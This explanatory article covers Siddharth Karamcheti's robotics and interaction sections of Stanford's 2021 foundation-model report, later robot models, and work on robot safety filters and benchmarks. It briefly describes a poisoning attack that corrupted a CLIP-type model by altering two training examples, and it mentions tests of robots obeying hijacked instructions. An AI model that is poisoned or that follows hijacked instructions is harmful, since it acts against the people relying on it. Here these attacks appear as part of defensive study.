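# Siddharth Karamcheti's part in the Stanford report "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"

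## The 2021 report and the sections Karamcheti wrote

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on a broad body of data and can then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term in August 2021. More than 100 people at Stanford University wrote the report, which ranges from language and vision to law, computer hardware and the environment. Siddharth Karamcheti, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, led its section on robotics and co-wrote its section on interaction, which covers how people build and use AI applications.

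### From broad training to a particular task

A model of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Google's developers trained BERT, a language model released in 2018, by hiding some of the words in ordinary text and having the network predict each one from the words around it. If the third word of "I like Brussels sprouts" is hidden, the original text supplies the answer, "Brussels". A program can therefore check every prediction and adjust the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely next time, without anyone labelling the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. It can use far more text than people could label, and to predict missing words well across all that text, a network has to learn a lot about grammar, word meaning and subject matter.

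Few people, however, want a model just to fill gaps in text. Bommasani and colleagues describe the trained model as an intermediate product that generally needs to be adapted before anyone should use it. For example, engineers at a film website who want to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones can attach a small output layer to BERT, feed in a modest number of reviews that people have already sorted, and adjust the parameters until the output agrees with the sorting. This is called fine-tuning. Another team can fine-tune the same copy of BERT to answer questions or pick out the names of people and companies. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made a lighter kind of adaptation practical, in which the user describes the task in a written prompt and the parameters stay the same.

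In the report by Bommasani and colleagues, Isabel Papadimitriou and Christopher Manning write that the best system of 2018 scored 73.1% on a New York State science exam for eighth-graders, and that an adapted foundation model scored 91.6% a year later. That is a single exam, but they also report that slightly adapted models beat purpose-built systems by a wide margin on most of the standard language tasks.

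The report's section on theory, by Aditi Raghunathan and six co-authors, describes training and adaptation as two minimisations. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, and let the loss be a number that grows as the guesses get worse. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over the broad data. Adaptation starts from that θ and looks for a second set of values, γ, with the lowest average loss on examples of the particular task. In fine-tuning, γ covers all the parameters, starting from their trained values; in methods that need less computation, it may cover only a small classifier on top of the network. Nothing in this scheme guarantees that success at the first step makes success at the second possible. A network could in principle be excellent at predicting missing words and useless for film reviews. Raghunathan and her co-authors saw the main theoretical puzzle about foundation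 models as why success at the first step so often leads to success at the second. Prompting falls outside the scheme, since it involves no second minimisation.

Neural networks and self-supervised learning were already decades old in 2021, but the scale at which they were used had grown. Bommasani and colleagues credit better hardware, much more training data, and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of that hardware. The speed and memory of graphics processors had grown about tenfold in four years. They also note that self-supervised language models were a specialism within language research before 2019, but that most of the field built on them afterwards.

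### Emergence and homogenization

Emergence is one of two terms central to the report's argument about why these models matter. It means that a system's behaviour arises from training rather than being explicitly built in. The standard example is the step from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. GPT-3 could perform a new task from a description in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next word and had not expected this ability. In the section on AI safety, Alex Tamkin and his co-authors note that GPT-2 already showed faint signs of the same ability. "Emergent" therefore describes a steep and unforeseen improvement here better than the appearance of an entirely new ability.

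Homogenization means that more and more applications rest on the same methods and eventually the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues trace both tendencies through thirty years of AI research. From the 1990s, machine learning replaced hand-written rules with behaviour inferred from examples, and one general algorithm could serve many applications. With deep learning, around 2010, experts no longer had to decide which features of an image or a sentence mattered, and one network design could serve many applications. With foundation models, applications share the trained network itself. By 2021, almost all the leading language systems were adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

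An improvement to one of those few models benefits everything developers build on it, and a flaw spreads in the same way. Emergence makes the flaws harder to find, because nobody who builds such a model knows everything it can do or every way it can fail. Bommasani and colleagues called aggressive homogenization under these conditions "risky business".

Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li wrote the section on security. They cite an attack on models of the same type as CLIP, OpenAI's model for images and text, that succeeded by altering two out of three million training examples. Someone who corrupts a shared model in this way may affect every application that depends on it. But they also argue that a provider that successfully defends the shared model protects its customers too, and there is experimental evidence that a model's resistance to one kind of malicious input can survive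 adaptation.

Bommasani and colleagues write in their abstract that all the adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model. In the introduction, they allow that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable if developers take precautions further down the line, such as adding a filter. It is easier to defend the milder claim that a flaw reaches every application by default, and each developer then has to notice it and deal with it separately.

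Most of this evidence came from language. Karamcheti and his co-authors on the robotics section judged that existing models would not be enough for robots, so they described a kind of model they hoped would be built.

### How the report came about

The report began with an informal group of students, faculty and researchers that formed at Stanford in March 2021. Some members worked on AI, while others wanted to apply the new models in medicine or law, or had concerns about their ethics and economics. According to Bommasani and colleagues, as the members talked they found large gaps in their understanding of one another's subjects and no publication that covered the whole topic, so they decided to write one.

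Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived the report and its structure. He and Rishi Bommasani led the writing and gave guidance on individual sections, but separate teams wrote most of the text. Drew Hudson made the figures. The report has 26 sections in four parts: six on capabilities, three on applications, eleven on technology and six on society. Both of Karamcheti's sections are in the part on capabilities. Much of the text surveys existing research, and cross-references link the sections. The group behind the report became a permanent body, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, within the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

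One motive for the report was universities' limited role in developing foundation models. Companies built nearly all of these models, and outsiders could study them only in part. OpenAI, for example, had not released GPT-3 itself, but gave a limited pool of people access through an online interface. Even when a company published a finished model, very few academic researchers could afford to repeat the training. Bommasani and colleagues wanted universities to have a larger role in shaping the technology, and proposed public investment in computing like that made in the Hubble Space Telescope. Stanford researchers stood to gain from such investment, which is a reason to read this part as advocacy, though the difficulty they described was real.

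Karamcheti worked directly on Mistral, the center's project for training language models in a way that other researchers could reproduce. The project is unrelated to the French company of that name, founded in 2023. Karamcheti's website lists the project's code, saved copies of the models, and an account of the work that he wrote in August 2021 with Laurel Orr, who also co-wrote the report's data section. Bommasani was on the team, and Liang was one of its advisers.

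### Karamcheti's share of the work

Nine people wrote the robotics section. Karamcheti's name comes first, and he marks himself as its lead in his own list of publications. He is fourth of six on the interaction section, after Joon Sung Park, Chris Donahue and Mina Lee and before Dorsa Sadigh and Michael Bernstein. He lists no other part of the report as his. Only he and Sadigh worked on both sections. Sadigh, who works on robotics and human-robot interaction, supervised his doctorate jointly with Liang. He had already done research on language and human-robot interaction as an undergraduate at Brown University, where he took degrees in computer science and literary arts.

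The two sections cite three of his earlier papers. The oldest, *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), dates from his time at Brown and concerns two ways of telling a robot what to do. A person can name a goal ("go to the kitchen") or spell out the actions ("take three steps forward, then turn left"). A goal translates easily into a reward function, a numerical score of how well the robot is doing, and a planning program can then search for moves that raise the score. Step-by-step instructions fit that method badly because the route matters as well as the destination. Karamcheti and his co-authors built a hybrid system that accepts both kinds. The robotics section cites the paper and four others where it lists natural language as one way a person might describe a task.

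*Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (2020), which he wrote with Sadigh and Liang, deals with commands that are new to a system. The user breaks such a command into simpler steps that the system can already handle, and the system stores the new command for later use. In the robotics section, this paper is one of two examples of interactive correction, in which a person corrects a robot while it works.

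The interaction section cites a 2021 paper by Karamcheti to support its point that a robotic tool designed for one group may fail people with different abilities unless it can adapt quickly. Of the three papers he published as first author that year, the most likely match is *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation*, which appeared in June, two months before the report. The paper addresses the difficulty of operating a robot arm, especially for people with physical disabilities, when the arm can move in many more ways than a simple control such as a joystick can express. Its system learns which arm movements the joystick directions should produce and uses a camera image to adapt them to the object at hand.

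These citations show where his research entered the report, but not who wrote the sentences around them, which the report does little to clarify. Bommasani and colleagues note that discussions ran across sections, so more people contributed to each one than its list of authors suggests, and that not every author holds every view in the report. Even the central term is explained in different ways. According to the introduction, foundation models "generally" learn by self-supervision, but Christopher Potts and his co-authors on the section about understanding make self-supervision the defining trait, and add that the term has no precise technical definition. A claim in the robotics section is therefore a joint statement by nine people, and a claim in the interaction section a joint statement by six. Neither is evidence of what Karamcheti alone believed, and there is even less reason to attribute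 opinions from the other 24 sections to him.

Georgia Tech now lists Karamcheti, who completed his doctorate in 2025, as an assistant professor in its School of Interactive Computing. In an August 2026 Georgia Tech news article, *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together*, he said he wants to build robots that work with a person in the room, ask for help when they need it and learn from that help.

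## How the robotics section proposed to build general-purpose robots

Karamcheti and his eight co-authors wanted a robot that could, for example, cook a new meal in a house where it had never been, using an unfamiliar stove and utensils. It would run on what they called a robotic foundation model, which developers could adapt to many robots, tasks and places.

Controlling a robot differs from processing text because the robot's actions change its later input. If a robot knocks over the milk, the next camera image shows a puddle, and the robot has to carry on from there. Engineers call this a closed loop. A small mistake can take the robot into a situation that none of its training examples cover, where a larger mistake is likely. Robotics problems also lack a common format. Many language problems take text as input and produce text as output, but one robotics problem may require a function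 from images to arm movements, and another a function from a person's request to a goal.

### Turning "make breakfast" into a score

Karamcheti and his co-authors discussed task specification, which means turning a person's description of a task into a measure of whether the robot has done it, typically a reward function. This measure guides the robot's learning and can help engineers find out where an attempt went wrong. They introduced the idea with the example of asking a robot to "make breakfast", by which one person may mean fried eggs, toast and orange juice, and another may mean idlis (South Indian steamed rice cakes) with sambar and filter coffee.

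A programmer could write a reward function that gives a point when there is toast on the plate, but it would not work for idlis. The authors suggested instead training a model on many images and descriptions, so that it can take any instruction and the current camera image and return a reward. For the instruction "put the egg in the pan", an image of an egg on the counter should get a low score and an image of an egg in the pan a high one. If the model has learned enough about words and kitchens in general, it should also give sensible scores for instructions and rooms that were not in its training data.

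This simple version fails on the breakfast example because neither the two words nor a picture of the kitchen shows which breakfast the person wants. To supply the missing information, the authors wanted the model to accept other kinds of description too, including a picture of the finished result, a video of a person doing the task, a choice between two attempts, and a correction while the robot is working.

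### One model for several questions

A robot also has to learn how to do the task. For this, the authors suggested that one model could learn the joint distribution over actions, sensor observations and rewards. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of the things it covers. Anyone who has it can fix some of those things and work out the probabilities of the rest. The section lists three uses, in which the vertical bar means "given":

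- Dynamics, p(future observations | actions, past observations), predicts what the sensors will register if the robot acts in a certain way.
- A policy, p(actions | observations, goal), gives the robot's next action.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, p(reward function | observations, actions), infers from someone's behaviour what that person was trying to achieve.

An invented example with two actions and two outcomes illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose that in a set of kitchen recordings someone either turns a stove knob or lifts a pan, and that the burner is hot or cold afterwards. A model has learned these joint probabilities:

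| | Burner hot | Burner cold |
|---|---|---|
| Knob turned | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Pan lifted | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The top row is enough to predict what happens after someone turns the knob: p(hot | knob) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90. The left-hand column is enough to find the action that goes with a hot burner: p(knob | hot) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.86. We can therefore use one model to answer a question about dynamics and, if a hot burner is the goal, a question about policy.

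Of the two probabilities, only p(knob | hot) depends on how often people turned the knob in the recordings. If they had turned it in 4% of the recordings instead of 40%, and the stoves worked as before, p(hot | knob) would still be 0.90. But p(knob | hot) would fall to 0.27, because most of the hot burners would already have been on when someone lifted a pan. A robot that chose actions from this distribution to get a hot burner would usually lift the pan. A model can therefore predict the effects of actions well and still choose them badly if its data contain too few examples of the right behaviour.

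No table could hold the probabilities of all possible camera images, so a neural network has to approximate them. The authors suggested training it to predict the elements of a recording one after another, much as GPT-3 predicts words. They also suggested objectives that need no rewards, such as predicting one sensor's signal from another's. A network trained on data from many kitchens might already represent that stoves usually stand against a wall and give heat only when they are on. It could then learn from a few demonstrations to fry an egg to a particular person's taste.

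### Four sources of data

The robotics section called data "the key stumbling block". Text and images were available on the web in huge quantities, but recordings of robots were scarce and covered few places, tasks and types of machine. Roboticists did not agree on which kinds of data would help most. The section proposed four sources of data and suggested all of them could be essential.

Recordings of real robots contain the exact movements that a policy has to produce. A person can steer the robot remotely or guide its arm by hand, or the robot can practise alone, but each method takes time and equipment, and a robot can do damage while it practises. Videos of people are plentiful and show far more kinds of places and tasks, but a human hand moves differently from a gripper, and a video contains no motor commands. Simulation can supply any amount of practice, including simulated touch,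 but skills learned in simulation may fail on a real robot because the simulated physics is inexact. Researchers had already transferred some skills to real robots by varying the simulated conditions at random. Language data can connect a robot's observations with the words people use for tasks and objects.

Developers have since combined these sources. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1, its 2025 model for humanoid robots, on human video, real and simulated robot recordings, and synthetic data. The model follows instructions in ordinary language. NVIDIA reports elsewhere that policies trained on both simulated and real demonstrations had a 38% higher success rate on average than policies trained on real demonstrations alone.

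### Karamcheti's later work, and a test at Toyota

Karamcheti's own research after 2021 followed much of this plan, beginning with human video and language. *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2023) introduced Voltron, a system trained on 168,000 short, captioned clips of people handling everyday objects. During training, the network had to fill in hidden parts of the video frames with the help of the caption. In one variant, it had to write the caption itself half of the time. Writing captions teaches a network more about what is happening in a scene than filling in hidden patches does, which mainly teaches it about edges, colours and textures.

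The team then froze the network and trained small additional networks on top of it for five kinds of robot problems. For a fair comparison, they retrained two earlier methods, MVP and R3M, on the same video frames. MVP only fills in hidden patches, while R3M learns by comparing frames with each other and with captions. At finding an object from a description such as "the blue black pen on the front left of the orange can", Voltron had an average precision of 89.38, against 63.30 for R3M and 49.58 for MVP. Voltron also beat MVP at finding places to grip an object, 85.15 to 72.94, although that task involves no language.

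In a simulated kitchen, the policies had to learn to control a robot arm using 5 to 25 demonstrations per task. Voltron again did best, but success rates were low for every method. Karamcheti and colleagues concluded that learning control from so little data was still an open problem. Captioned video had greatly improved perception, but the policies still had to learn movements from robot demonstrations.

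Karamcheti also took part in two large efforts to collect such demonstrations. For *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot. The recordings were not very varied. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) counted only about 300 scenes in them, so for *DROID* they sent copies of one robot set-up to 13 institutions, where 50 people spent a year steering the arms in homes, offices and laboratories. Software picked each task at random from a list, so that people would not favour the easy ones, and regularly prompted them to move the robot or change the lighting. They collected 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes. In tests on six tasks, adding these data improved policies by 20% on average over those that used existing large datasets.

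Seven of the robotics section's nine authors worked on DROID, as did Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who had objected in 2021 that foundation models lacked grounding in the physical world. DROID also shows how much work it takes to collect robot data. Fifty people produced 350 hours of recordings in a year, about as many hours as one person works in nine weeks.

*OpenVLA* (2024), for which Karamcheti was one of three corresponding authors, used existing foundation models to make up for the shortage. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The developers started with a model that could already answer questions about images, which had been built from an open language model and two image models. They then fine-tuned it on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment.

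A language model can output only tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, so the developers had to express movements as tokens. They described each movement with seven numbers and divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal steps. For example, if a gripper usually moves no more than 5 centimetres to either side at a time (an invented figure), each step is about 0.4 millimetres wide. They gave the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary new meanings, one for each step, and trained the model to predict movements the same way it had learned to predict words.

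OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, had a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks than RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion. Its developers released the model and the training code, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that many later systems build on it. But when the developers added DROID, a varied dataset, to the training mixture, the model's accuracy on it stayed low, so they removed it for the last third of training. They suspected that a larger model or a larger share of DROID data might be necessary.

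In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute measured how much broad training on robot data helps. The team trained "large behavior models", policies that learn many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies that learned one task from scratch. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, and the people who judged the trials did not know which policy was in control.

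The single-task policy never completed one of the new tasks, setting a breakfast table. A large behavior model fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations for this task did better than the single-task policy trained on all of them. In simulation, performance on new tasks rose steadily as the TRI team added more data to the broad training. Without fine-tuning, however, the broadly trained models were no better than the single-task policies in any of eight real-world comparisons, and worse in three. The team later found an error in its data preparation that may have contributed to this. As hoped in the 2021 section, broad training reduced the number of demonstrations needed to teach a robot a new task, but it did not eliminate the need for them.

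### Robot models in 2026

Vision-language-action models learn a policy, which is only one of the section's three uses for a joint distribution. Some of the strongest robot models of 2026 also predict what will happen next. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes these "world action models", which are built on video-prediction networks and predict the robot's movements and future camera views together. This is close to the 2021 proposal, except that the models don't predict the reward.

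It also makes human video more useful. A video of someone pushing a part into a slot shows what happens when the part meets the slot, and a model can learn to predict that even though the video contains no motor commands. NVIDIA presented a world action model called GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026. According to Yi Yuqin (易玉琴, 2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("NVIDIA's summer, the embodied-model companies' winter?"), the company trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of recordings of remotely steered robots. The robot recordings are 67 times as long as DROID.

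NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that were new to the robot. Without a demonstration, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. Docca (2026) gives a more favourable figure in *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's own announcement, reporting that it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The average success rate rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Yi adds that the five demonstrations required less than three minutes of robot data. This closely resembles the egg-frying example, in which a robot learns a person's preferences from a few demonstrations. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, describes a system from the Californian company Figure that is meant to let humanoid robots use their skills in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar objects.

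General-purpose models can now also control robots. Yi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. On another simulated benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using agent software, succeeded in 74.8% of tasks, more than the specialised robot models in the same comparison. But it took 18.56 seconds on average to choose an action, while the small version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds.

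The 2021 section's claim that "existing foundation models will not suffice" was true of the models available then. GPT-3 had no camera input, and even in 2024 the OpenVLA developers needed almost a million demonstrations to turn an image-and-language model into a robot policy. They also had to retrain its visual part, perhaps because it had not learned enough spatial detail from web images. Developers of such models often leave that part unchanged. But the section's conclusion that robots needed new types of models was only partly right. OpenVLA is an existing type of model with additional training, and its developers describe existing foundation models as "a core building block". By late 2026, general-purpose models were outperforming specialised ones in some simulated tests, and speed is now a stronger reason than ability for using a separate robot model.

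### The argument over data

In 2025 and 2026, people disagreed about whether more data would be enough to produce general-purpose robots. Those who think so expect robotics to progress as language models did. GeekPark (极客公园, 2026), in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, suggests that AI for the physical world is approaching its "GPT-3 moment". It describes a robot that researchers had taught to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana across the table and swept with it. NVIDIA (2026) called human data "the most scalable source of robot intelligence" when it introduced a predecessor of its GR00T 2 model. In its tests of GR00T 2 on 72 real-robot tasks, average progress rose from 50% to 70% as the company added human video.

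Independent evidence also supports the section's suggestion that human video could help fill the data gap. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model initially trained on 50,000 hours of human recordings and no other data. After further training on robot data, it succeeded more often on real robots than a version trained without the human recordings, especially in scenes that looked different from those in training.

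The gains are uneven, though. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. On a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by about a fifth for both a vision-language-action model and a world action model. Errors in predicting wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The researchers think this is because human and robot hands differ and hand movements are hard to measure exactly from video. If so, more video of the same kind would do little to improve the delicate finger work that many household tasks require.

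Yuan and colleagues describe the trend in wrist error with the formula E = a + b log₁₀ p, where p is the percentage of the human data used and b is negative. Each tenfold increase in data therefore reduces the error by the same amount. Karamcheti also spoke of diminishing returns in 2026. In a simulated kitchen, the hundredfold increase in data raised one model's success rate from 38.3% to 43.8% and the other's from 39.6% to 45.4%. That is 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts. Either difference could be due to chance, though both models improved. The variety of the video seems to matter more than the number of hours. When the researchers used a single collection instead of a mixture of similar size, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high.

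Sceptics can also point to improvements that did not come from more robot data. In a test Yi describes, GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toys. Alone, it succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts, depending on the toy. When NVIDIA added a reasoning model to plan the work, check progress and deal with dropped parts, successes rose to 97 or 98. Yi expects touch, control of contact forces and recovery from errors to need a lot more engineering. He also notes that nobody has yet shown that either GR00T 2 or Claude Fable 5.2 can work reliably for long periods in a complex industrial setting.

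## Risks to people near robots and to users of AI applications

A robot can injure someone or break something without anyone acting on its output, so Karamcheti and his co-authors on the robotics section expected its safety risks to differ from those of a language model. They also wrote that engineers have to set safety limits before a robot collects data in a new place, but may need that data to know which limits to set.

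Engineers might tell a kitchen robot to keep its distance from people and never to drop anything. The robot could follow both rules and still put a plastic bowl on a hot burner. The engineers could then add a rule about hot surfaces, but the bowl would already have melted. They could start with much stricter rules, but a robot that may hardly touch anything learns little. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" warned that safety requirements could make a robot worse at its task or cause it to fail in new ways.

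"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" suggests that engineers could simplify a kitchen robot's surroundings so that nothing can break, or build the robot so that it cannot get into a situation it cannot recover from. They could also replace whatever it breaks, and have it tidy up after each attempt so that it can keep practising. Realistic simulators and formal guarantees might show in advance how the robot would behave.

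Most of these remedies protect dishes better than they protect people. Using plastic cups does not make a kitchen safer for a child who reaches across the worktop, and a robot that has practised only with plastic has not learned how hard it can grip a glass. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, but it includes only the hazards that programmers thought of, so part of the circular problem returns.

### When it is too late to stop

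"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" pointed to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for formal guarantees. This method finds the states from which a robot can still avoid harm.

A robot arm that is moving towards someone's hand at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 cm to stop. This distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 metres. If the hand is 20 cm away, the arm can stop with 7.5 cm to spare. If the hand is 10 cm away, the arm hasn't touched it yet, but will hit it at about 0.22 metres per second even at full braking. A rule that only forbids contact therefore takes effect too late. At this speed, any distance under 12.5 cm is already unsafe, and at twice the speed, any distance under 50 cm is.

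*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the general form. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let h(s) be a safety margin that is negative when a failure has happened. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as it can from now on:

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here a is an action and f(s, a) is the state it leads to. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value that any next action can achieve. In the example, the margin is the gap between the arm and the hand. At a gap of 20 cm the value is 7.5 cm, and at 10 cm it is −2.5 cm because the arm would need another 2.5 cm to stop.

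Engineers can use these values in a safety filter. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines this as a filter that monitors the robot continuously and changes an action only if that action would endanger future safety. Engineers can leave the policy that performs the task unchanged, which is useful when the policy is a very large neural network that nobody fully understands.

### Safety from camera images

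The calculation for the arm needs a distance, a speed and a braking rate. A vision-language-action model receives camera images, which don't contain any of these as numbers. No one can write equations for how a picture of a kitchen will change when the robot moves. A single image also doesn't show how fast a person is walking or who is standing behind an open cupboard door.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the method to images. The researchers trained a world model, a network that compresses each image into a set of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. They also trained a classifier to recognise failures from these numbers, such as a bag that has spilled its contents. They then ran an approximate reachability calculation on the compressed states. When the robot is about to reach a state from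 which a spill is inevitable, the filter overrides its action. The filter can therefore cover hazards such as spills, which the older method could not easily handle because they are hard to express as distances and speeds. But the safety guarantee can fail because the networks only approximate the calculation.

A filter can also fail because the camera misses the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a simulated vehicle that heats up in a hot region. An infrared camera shows the heat, but an ordinary camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left the region. The researchers wanted to know whether a filter trained on ordinary images learns to avoid overheating or just to avoid seeing it. In the second case, it could keep the vehicle in the hot region, where no damage is visible.

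A related fault makes filters too cautious. If the compression discards the detail that separates a safe situation from a dangerous one, a filter that blocks every dangerous action will also block safe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this excess caution. The researchers compared filters that use an existing world model with filters whose world model also learned from safety labels and filters that have a separate safety network.

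*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) proposes making wheeled robots safer around moving people by training one safety filter to copy another. The first filter gets everyone's exact position in a realistic digital copy of the building and calculates the smallest safe correction to each command. The second learns to make the same correction from the robot's speed, the command and three recent camera frames, which together show motion. It can copy only corrections that depend on what the camera has seen, so people outside the picture are still at risk.

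*AnySafe* (2025) addresses the circular problem more directly. Its filter can take a new limit while the robot is in use, given as an image of the situation to avoid. During training, the researchers treated any image in their data as a possible limit, so the filter doesn't need retraining for each new one. In the kitchen example, the engineers could show it a picture of a bowl on a burner, but they would first have to think of that hazard or discover it when a bowl was ruined.

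### How often robot models break safety rules

In the usual tests, a robot succeeds if it finishes its task, even if it knocks something over. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore checked 24 vision-language-action policies against safety rules in simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. They counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 newtons of force (about the weight of 20 kilograms), pushed an object that wasn't part of the task more than 5 millimetres, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees.

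Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on average, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. OpenVLA, which Karamcheti worked on, succeeded in 69.4% of tabletop runs and followed the rules in 77.4%, while NVIDIA's newer GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% and followed the rules in 72.0%. Among five kitchen policies, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed close to half.

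These figures do not measure how often a robot would injure someone. The simulated scenes contained no people, the simulated forces may be inaccurate, and moving a salt shaker 6 millimetres does not hurt anyone. But the researchers also found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successful ones on a small real arm. When they trained one model on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, and its success rate fell by less than a percentage point.

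Fan and colleagues scored each run after it had finished, so they could change a rule without repeating the run. In simulation, a rule that comes too late does no harm, so it makes sense to look for missing rules there first. Other simulated tests cover more kinds of danger. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13 categories, including getting in a collaborator's way and obeying hijacked instructions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight vision-language-action models on physical safety and the meaning of instructions. According to *SafeStage* (2026), the tasks in *LIBERO-Safety* include refusing unsafe instructions.

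Even a simple rule can depend on the task. Fan and colleagues had to switch off the tilt rule when the task was to put a bottle in a wine rack, because the bottle has to tilt. The Stanford Robotics Center's *From Foundation Models to Working Robots* similarly reports that a panel including Chelsea Finn, a co-author of the robotics section, thought a fixed limit on a robot's behaviour was not enough, since safety depends on the object, the place and who is nearby. A model with broad knowledge may account for these factors better than a formula can, but its decisions are much harder to verify. A lower-level filter for clear dangers such as collisions would still be useful.

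### Easier to build, harder to predict

Most of the applications in the interaction section are software rather than robots. Karamcheti and his five co-authors used two terms that Brad Myers and colleagues had applied to software tools in 2000. The "threshold" is how hard it is to build something with a tool, and the "ceiling" is how good the result can be. Karamcheti and his co-authors expected foundation models to lower the threshold and raise the ceiling.

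Designers usually improve an application by testing a rough version on users and revising it. This was slow when every version needed its own AI model. A shop that wanted to sort customers' emails into complaints and orders had to collect labelled emails and train a classifier. If the staff then asked for a third category, the shop had to redo much of that work. With a model like GPT-3, the designer can add the category to a written prompt and test it the same afternoon. The same model can also draft replies, which the classifier could not do.

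This generality also makes the application less predictable. The classifier can only err by choosing the wrong label, but GPT-3 can produce any text, so it might answer the email when the shop wanted a label, or invent a category. The designer cannot test every possible output, and users find it hard to predict what the application will do. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" recommended fine-tuning, better prompts and ready-made formats for particular tasks. These measures work partly by narrowing what the model does, so a developer may have to give up some of what the application could do to make it reliable.

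"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" calls for applications that extend people's abilities and leave them in control. An email program could save time by sending routine replies itself, or it could wait for approval so that the user can catch a promise they never meant to make. Developers have to weigh the time saved against the user's control, and the report calls for the people affected to take part in the design.

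They worried about bias that nobody notices. People can object when a model openly expresses a view that offends a community, but a model may also rely on a prejudice in its decisions without ever stating it. They saw that monitoring models for such bias would place a heavy burden on the groups that use them. A shop's staff, for example, would have to compare many replies before they noticed that customers with foreign names got shorter ones.

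On authorship, the section mostly asks questions. If a model writes our emails, will people still trust that a message expresses what the sender thinks? Who owns the text, and will our own writing change? The section also notes that models learn from records of the past, and asks how people could use them to get the future they want rather than repeat that past.

### A community's own moderator, and a robot for one user

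"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" suggests that users might become developers themselves, and its main example is online moderation. A general classifier for offensive comments does not suit every community. Some forums on Reddit tolerate sexual content, while a science forum may reject a harmless anecdote because it has no research behind it. The members of the science forum could agree on a description such as "comments that make a medical claim from personal experience alone", perhaps with a few examples. A foundation model would then flag new comments that fit the description.

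"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" warned that people could silence members of a community by misusing a model that removes comments fitting a written description. Whoever controls the description could add "comments that undermine confidence in the moderators", and the model would remove complaints faster than a human censor could.

A community can also silence some of its members by accident. In an invented example, 10,000 comments arrive in a day, 100 of them break the rules, and the model judges 95% of each kind correctly. It removes 95 comments that break the rules and 495 that do not. The mistakes could fall mostly on people who write in a dialect. An appeals process would help with both problems, provided that someone other than the description's author hears the appeals.

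The other example is a robotic tool that doesn't work for users with different abilities. A joystick-controlled arm designed for people with steady hands might treat another user's tremor as a series of commands. If the designers smooth out small movements, the arm may ignore someone who can move the stick only slightly. No single setting suits both users, so the arm has to adapt to each one. The authors hoped that foundation models could do this from a few examples and better balance direct control and automation for each person.

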